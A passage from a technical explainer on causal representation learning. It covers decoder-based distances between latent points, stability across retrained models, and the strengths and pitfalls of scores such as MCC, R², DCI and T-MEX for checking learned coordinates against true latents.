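The decoder method moves the choice of scale from the latent space to the data. If laboratory A's values are the true radii, three ways to measure the distance between pictures give:

| Distance between pictures | Image 3 to image 4 | Image 4 to image 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the disc's edge moves | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Area that changes colour | 22 | 264 | 12 |
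| Change in the log of the diameter | 0.29 | 0.92 | 3.2 |

All laboratories would agree on every entry, and each row describes the pictures. But the rows correspond to different scales (radius, area and log radius), so the analyst still has to decide which kind of change matters.

Syrota and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that most data come with units of measurement, which make the choice easier, and that stating the choice makes an analysis more transparent. Their reply is convincing for lengths or temperatures but less so for photographs. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that pixel distances match human perception poorly and are very sensitive to changes that people cannot see. Distances based on the internal features of an ordinary image classifier can have similar weaknesses.

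Some decoders output a probability distribution, such as one over the activity counts of each gene in a cell. For these, *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) describes the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how easily data could distinguish two nearby distributions. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) extends the approach to classifiers, where the analyst must also choose which network layer to treat as the output.

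### Stability across retrained models

In the experiment with 30 retrained models and 100 pairs of images, Syrota and colleagues took each pair's distance in every model and divided the standard deviation of those distances by their mean. A lower ratio means a more stable distance. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used three of the digit classes and a decoder that met all their assumptions. For CelebA, a collection of faces, they used a standard variational autoencoder, whose decoder might map two latent points to the same image.

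A one-sided t-test comparing geodesic with Euclidean distances gave t = −8.64 for MNIST and t = −22.33 for CelebA, with p = 1.00 for both. The paper's null hypothesis is the hoped-for result, that geodesic distances vary less. A p-value of 1.00 therefore gives no reason to reject that hypothesis, but is not by itself evidence for it.

The negative t values show that geodesic distances varied less, and they are far enough from zero that a test of the opposite null hypothesis would give p-values below one in a trillion. With 100 pairs, the differences amount to about one standard deviation for the digits and two to three for the faces. The p-values would somewhat overstate the certainty, because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and are not independent.

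A follow-up paper, *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026), compared variational autoencoders that differed in their random starting points and used two kinds of latent distribution. Across these models, distances measured through the decoder had correlations above 0.97, while Euclidean distances had correlations of only 0.71 for MNIST and 0.61 for FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. The models did not fit the data equally well, so the agreement extends beyond the exact equivalence that the earlier theorems assume.

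Shared distances can also connect laboratories that have no pictures in common. Each laboratory computes the distances among its own pictures, and an algorithm searches for the map between the latent spaces that best preserves these distances and the distribution of the pictures. The correct map is the only solution if the surface of possible pictures has no symmetry that also preserves their distribution. With a single coordinate, a reversal is such a symmetry if the distribution of distances along the curve is symmetric about its middle. If the distribution is lopsided, the two laboratories can tell which ends of their coordinates match, but not which end contains the large discs.

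The researchers fitted the map on separate samples of images, then tested it on 10,000 others. Across the two kinds of latent distribution, it matched 95.5% of MNIST images to their own representation in the other model, compared with 57.1% for the best alternative that used no labels or known pairs. On faces, 28 of 35 attempts succeeded. In the other seven, the map matched faces to their mirror images, because reflecting faces left to right barely changes their distribution. An analyst should therefore check such a map with a few pictures that both models have encoded.

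### Injectivity and computing cost

The theorems do not apply if a decoder gives two latent points the same picture, because the picture then has no unique latent value. Ordinary variational autoencoders allow this. The CelebA results suggest that the distances can remain fairly stable anyway, but no theorem guarantees it. Syrota and colleagues note that normalizing flows and diffusion models, two other kinds of generative model, give different latent points different pictures.

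Decoders are also unreliable where training data are sparse. Both teams trained eight decoders for each model and made paths longer where the decoders disagree, to keep paths away from such regions.

Finding a geodesic requires a separate optimization for every pair of images. Syrota and colleagues (2026) avoid this by measuring the decoded length of the straight line between two latent points. In tests on FashionMNIST models, these lengths exceeded the geodesic distances by a median of 12% to 16%, and the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.97. For 67 images encoded by two models, the correlation between the models' distances was 0.994 with geodesics and 0.981 with straight lines.

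The shortcut loses the exact guarantee because a straight line in one latent space is usually curved in another. A path that changes only one coordinate is an exception, since it stays straight under an elementwise reparameterization. Even the shortcut requires the decoder's slopes at many points, and *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) introduces an approximation that reduces computation by not recomputing them each time.

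### What each option makes readable

The table assumes that the coordinate is already identifiable up to a monotone map, except where the added assumptions identify it themselves.

| Added information | Main assumption | Main cost | What becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on some observations | The label measures this latent | Many labels for narrow bounds | Bounds in real units, or estimates with error |
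| Two exact labels | Only affine maps remain | Justifying the stronger guarantee | Values in real units |
| Several instruments | Linear readings, independent errors | At least three measures in the simplest case | Differences in one instrument's units |
| Response curve for yes-or-no answers | The curve is correct | Many questions | Differences in log-odds |
| True latent distribution | The distribution is correct for this population | Outside knowledge | Values in real units, once oriented |
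| One distribution chosen by convention | None about the true scale | Values depend on the population | Reproducible positions, up to reversal |
| Distributions fixed in several environments | One decoder can fit them all | Possible misfit | Reproducible values and orientation |
| Triangular decoder and a fixed distribution | As many latents as measurements | Values depend on the order of the measurements | Reproducible values and orientation |
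| Distance between observations | Injective decoder, suitable data metric | Heavy computation | Distances in the units of the data |
| Linear mixing | The data are linear in the latents | Poor fit if the relation is curved | Ratios of differences; ratios of values if zero is fixed |
| Ordering of combinations | The conjoint conditions hold | Many reliable comparisons | Ratios of differences, within and between factors |

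## Checking a learned coordinate against known values

Researchers choose the latent values in a simulation, so they can compare every fitted coordinate with the truth. A fair score should be at its maximum for every solution that is correct under the theorem. For von Kügelgen and colleagues, a correct solution can differ from the truth only in the scale of each latent and in an ordering consistent with the graph. The usual scores can be low for a correct coordinate because of its scale, and high for one that mixes several latents.

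### The mean correlation coefficient

*Who Guards the Guardians?* reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. The most common score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which 25 of the papers used.

To compute it, one correlates every true latent with every fitted coordinate and ignores the signs. One then pairs latents with coordinates, one to one, so that the correlations add up to as much as possible. The score is the average over the pairs:

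MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

Here d is the number of latents, ẑ is the list of fitted coordinates and π is the pairing. Suppose size has correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 with the first and second coordinates, and shade has correlations of −0.8 and 0.2. The best pairing matches size with the second coordinate and shade with the first, giving a score of 0.85. Because the signs don't count, a model with every coordinate reversed can still score 1.

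The Pearson version uses ordinary linear correlation and the Spearman version uses rank correlation. If z is standard normal, its linear correlation with exp(az) is a/√(exp(a²) − 1) for positive a. Each coordinate in the table recovers z perfectly:

| Learned coordinate | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 |
| exp(z) | 0.76 | 1 |
| exp(2z) | 0.27 | 1 |

A researcher who saw only the 0.27 would probably conclude that training had failed. The Pearson version is suitable when a theorem identifies the latent variables up to affine maps, and the Spearman version when it identifies them up to monotone maps.

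Even Spearman correlation is too strict when the support has a gap. The coordinate in an earlier example kept the order of the small discs and reversed the order of the large ones, which the theorem allows. If half the discs are small and sizes are evenly spread within each group, that coordinate's Spearman correlation with size is only 0.75.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports both versions and a third, based on the randomized dependence coefficient, which measures correlation between nonlinear functions of the two variables. The third is more permissive, but in the simulations in *Who Guards the Guardians?* it gave random coordinates scores well above zero, and larger samples did not fix this.

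Papers also use the name MCC for other calculations. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a small neural network to predict each true parameter from each coordinate, and averages the best result for each parameter. Changes of scale do not lower this score. But it does not pair coordinates with parameters one-to-one, so one coordinate can count as the match for two parameters.

### Mixtures that score well

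When latents depend on each other, the MCC rewards mixing. Suppose size and shade each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. A coordinate equal to their sum has covariance 1 + ρ with each and variance 2 + 2ρ, so its correlation with each is

√((1 + ρ)/2)

The Pearson correlation between size and the mixture of size and shade is 0.71 when the two are independent and 0.97 when ρ = 0.9. Using ranks does not reveal the mixing, because for jointly normal latents the Spearman correlation at ρ = 0.9 is also 0.97. At that value of ρ, the mixture has a higher Pearson correlation with size than exp(z) does, even though exp(z) depends only on size.

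Yao and colleagues use a similar example, with one latent recovered separately and two mixed. For a fixed mixture like the sum, the MCC approaches its maximum of 1 only as the dependence between the two mixed latents becomes perfect, so their statement that it would reach 1 is not quite right. With ρ = 0.9 and both mixed coordinates equal to the sum, the average over all three latents is 0.98. Their warning still stands, since few readers would suspect mixing from a score of 0.98.

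Two coordinates that both equal the sum have lost information, but a mixture that loses nothing can score even higher. For example, one coordinate could be size plus half of shade, and the other shade plus half of size. A formula in *Who Guards the Guardians?* gives each coordinate a correlation with its main latent of 0.89 if ρ = 0 and 0.99 if ρ = 0.9, even though the encoder is the same in both cases.

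In a simulation, one can avoid this by drawing size and shade independently for the test pictures, however they were related in training. The sum then scores 0.71. But the test pictures will include combinations that were rare in training, and the encoder may handle those badly for other reasons.

High scores can also arise by chance. If a model has many more coordinates than there are true latents, some will correlate with a latent in a small sample even if all of them are noise. For m random coordinates and n observations, the expected score is roughly √(2 ln m / n), or about 0.24 with 4,096 coordinates and 300 observations. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark for causal representation learning, uses a version of the MCC that selects the best-matching coordinates from a larger set. This is convenient when the number of latents is unknown, but chance correlations can inflate the score. Shuffling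 the true values among the pictures and recomputing the score shows how much of it is due to chance.

The MCC can also be high when the encoder omits latents. If the program averages only over matched pairs, an encoder that returns one of ten latents and drops the other nine gets a score of 1.

### Scores based on prediction

R² is the share of a latent's variance that the best possible prediction from a coordinate explains:

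R² = Var(E[zᵢ | ẑⱼ]) / Var(zᵢ)

The best prediction can undo any invertible change of scale, so exp(z) scores 1. This requires a flexible regression rather than a straight line.

But a coordinate can predict a latent that it does not encode. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the second latent is a times the first plus independent noise e, and the coordinate is an invertible function of the first latent alone. Its R² for the second latent is then

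a² Var(z₁) / (a² Var(z₁) + Var(e))

Suppose size has variance 1 and shade equals size plus independent noise. If the noise has variance 1, a learned coordinate that recovers size perfectly predicts shade with an R² of 0.5. If the noise has variance 0.01, the R² is 0.99. The coordinate contains only size in both cases, so a high R² shows that it predicts shade well, but not that it has mixed shade in.

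R² is more suitable when a theorem identifies only a block. Predicting each latent from the whole block shows whether the block still contains the information about that latent, though any invertible mixture within the block also gives an R² of 1. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) uses R² for blocks and the MCC for single coordinates, and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) divides them similarly.

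DCI disentanglement, a related score, uses a model trained to predict each latent from all the coordinates, and measures how much each coordinate's importance is concentrated on one latent. If the model uses decision trees, applying an increasing function to a coordinate barely affects the score. However, *Who Guards the Guardians?* proves that the score falls below 1 for a perfect encoder if one latent is an exact function of another. For example, if a simulation listed both the radius and the area of each disc, the trees could predict either quantity from either coordinate, which would lower the encoder's score.

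### T-MEX

Yao and colleagues propose a score that deals with dependence directly, the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX. One computes it in three steps:

1. Write down the links that the theorem promises. For the discs, the first coordinate should follow size and nothing else, and the second should follow shade and nothing else.
2. For every latent and every coordinate, test whether the two are independent given all the other latents. Record a link wherever the test rejects independence.
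3. Count the places where the recorded links differ from the promised ones. A score of zero means that they all agree.

Among discs of the same size, a coordinate that contains only size is unrelated to shade, however strongly size and shade are correlated overall. A coordinate that is the sum of size and shade still varies with shade among those discs, so testing for a relation to shade at fixed size can detect the mixing. Changing a coordinate's scale does not affect conditional independence, so exp(2z) has the same conditional dependences in the population as z.

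A correct model can score above zero because, at a significance level of 5%, each link that should be absent has up to a 5% chance of appearing anyway. One coordinate tested against three latents has two such links, so the expected score is at most 0.10 if the tests never miss the real link. For ten coordinates and ten latents, false alarms alone could add up to 4.5 to the expected score. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests when all the tests use the same sample.

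Their simulation has three hidden variables, and the method should recover the first one alone. Model A trained for 50,001 steps and model B for only 51. Model C is model A's coordinate plus 0.2 times the second latent minus 0.1 times the third. The table gives averages over 50 data sets of 4,096 observations each:

| Model | T-MEX | R² for latent 1 | R² for latent 2 | R² for latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
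| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C, deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Model A's 0.12 is within sampling error of the 0.10 expected from false alarms. Its R² values for latents 2 and 3 are high only because those latents depend on the first. T-MEX detects the mixing in C in every data set, whereas someone judging by R² might think that C separates the latents better than A, because C predicts the unwanted ones less well.

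But T-MEX counts links without measuring their strength, so with enough data, even trivial mixing counts as a full mismatch. C, a lightly contaminated copy of a good coordinate, therefore scores worse than B, which had hardly begun to learn. Yao and colleagues also used the coordinates to adjust for a confounder, and report that T-MEX tracked the error in the estimated treatment effect while R² did not.

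They then applied T-MEX to videos of ants from a randomized experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes grooming. They trained 2,400 classifiers to recognize grooming, varying the architecture, the training objective and the random seed. A classifier that overpredicts grooming in the exposed group will distort the estimated effect even if it is accurate overall, so they tested whether the predicted label is independent of exposure given the true label.

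Among the classifiers with over 80% accuracy, those that failed this test had larger errors in the estimated effect than those that passed (p = 0.0047). The p-value comes from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, although the paper states its hypothesis in terms of averages. Many of the classifiers differ only in a setting or the random seed, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

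The choice of conditional independence test matters because no useful test works for every distribution. A test that adjusts linearly can report links that do not exist, as partial correlation did earlier, which makes the score depend on the scale again. A flexible regression avoids this but needs more data. In the simulations in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, T-MEX needed about 500 observations to be reliable, while the MCC usually stabilized by 100.

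### A test on a physical system

Researchers usually test their methods on simulated data that meet the methods' own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a real apparatus, a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizing filters between them. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so the five true latents are known. A network trained with these values as labels could recover all five from the pictures, so the pictures contain enough information to identify them.

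Gamella and colleagues chose the inputs to meet each method's assumptions about the latents, so that only the step from latents to measurements was outside their control. They also repeated each test with a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. Two of the three methods gave these average scores over five training runs:

| Method | Score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, using interventions | MCC (Pearson) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
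| CITRIS, using sequences over time | R² with the intended latent | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² with another latent | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method received 60,000 pictures, 10,000 from ordinary operation and another 10,000 for each input, taken while that input was intervened on. Gamella and colleagues attribute its failure to noise in the real pictures, since the method assumes that the latents determine the picture exactly. A Pearson score of 0.285 does not prove failure by itself, because a coordinate that recovered z perfectly but reported it as exp(2z) would score 0.27. But the method returned a very different causal graph in each of the five runs, so a change of scale alone is unlikely to explain the low score.

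CITRIS failed on the simulated data too, so noise can't be the main reason for its failure. The test data had independent inputs, as in CITRIS's original evaluation, so a high R² with the wrong latent cannot come from dependence between the inputs.

The third method looks for latents shared by two sources of data. It recovered the three colours from the camera and a set of light sensors. It did not recover the filter angles from the camera and an angle sensor, although the sensor's reading was almost a linear function of the angle. The encoder for the camera pictures had failed to capture the angles.

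Gamella and colleagues point out that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, but success doesn't show that the method will work elsewhere.

### Agreement across refits

Most real datasets do not include the true latent values. An analyst can still train the model several times and compare the runs, which tests whether a coordinate is stable but not whether it is correct.

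The comparison has to allow for the maps that the theorem leaves open. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, by measuring the average distance between their representations of the same input, as a fraction of the width of the latent space. The distance was 0.219 after the best reordering of the coordinates and 0.131 after the best linear map, so the copies matched better as a whole than coordinate by coordinate. Applying ICA to each copy separately reduced the 0.219 only to 0.202. For coordinates known up to a monotone map, the natural comparison is the Spearman correlation between matched coordinates from different runs.

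The threshold for a match also matters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, which describes a language model's internal activity using a small set of features, five times with different random seeds. On average, 93.3% of its 15 features had a match in another run, compared with about 30% reported for large sparse autoencoders. A match meant a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means two features point in the same direction. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either. The average similarity was 0.886, but matches at a stricter threshold would be better evidence that the runs had found the same features.

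Different runs can also learn the same wrong coordinate, such as the sum of size and shade if the architecture favours it. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) proposes another score that needs no true values, based on how well separated the coordinates are. It calls the score a "non-causal proxy", since good separation does not show that the coordinates match the real factors.

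### A recommended order of checks

1. Plot the coordinate against each true latent, using pictures that were not in the training data. For one latent, the points should lie on a single rising or falling curve, or on one such curve for each piece of the support. The Spearman correlation summarizes the plot but cannot replace it. The sum of size and shade reaches 0.97 when ρ = 0.9, yet among discs of equal size its standard deviation is still 22% of its overall standard deviation.
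2. Check that the coordinate adds no information about the other latents. In a simulation, hold size fixed, redraw the picture with many different shades, and see whether the size coordinate moves. If the data are already collected, use T-MEX with a flexible test, and report how strong any unwanted links are.
3. Fix the orientation with reference pictures. The MCC, R² and T-MEX all give a reversed coordinate the same score.
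4. If no true values exist, retrain the model with different seeds and, if possible, different architectures. Match the coordinates by the size of their Spearman correlations, and orient them with the same reference pictures. Then repeat the second check with one run in place of the truth: given the first run's size coordinate, the second run's should carry no further information about the first run's shade coordinate.
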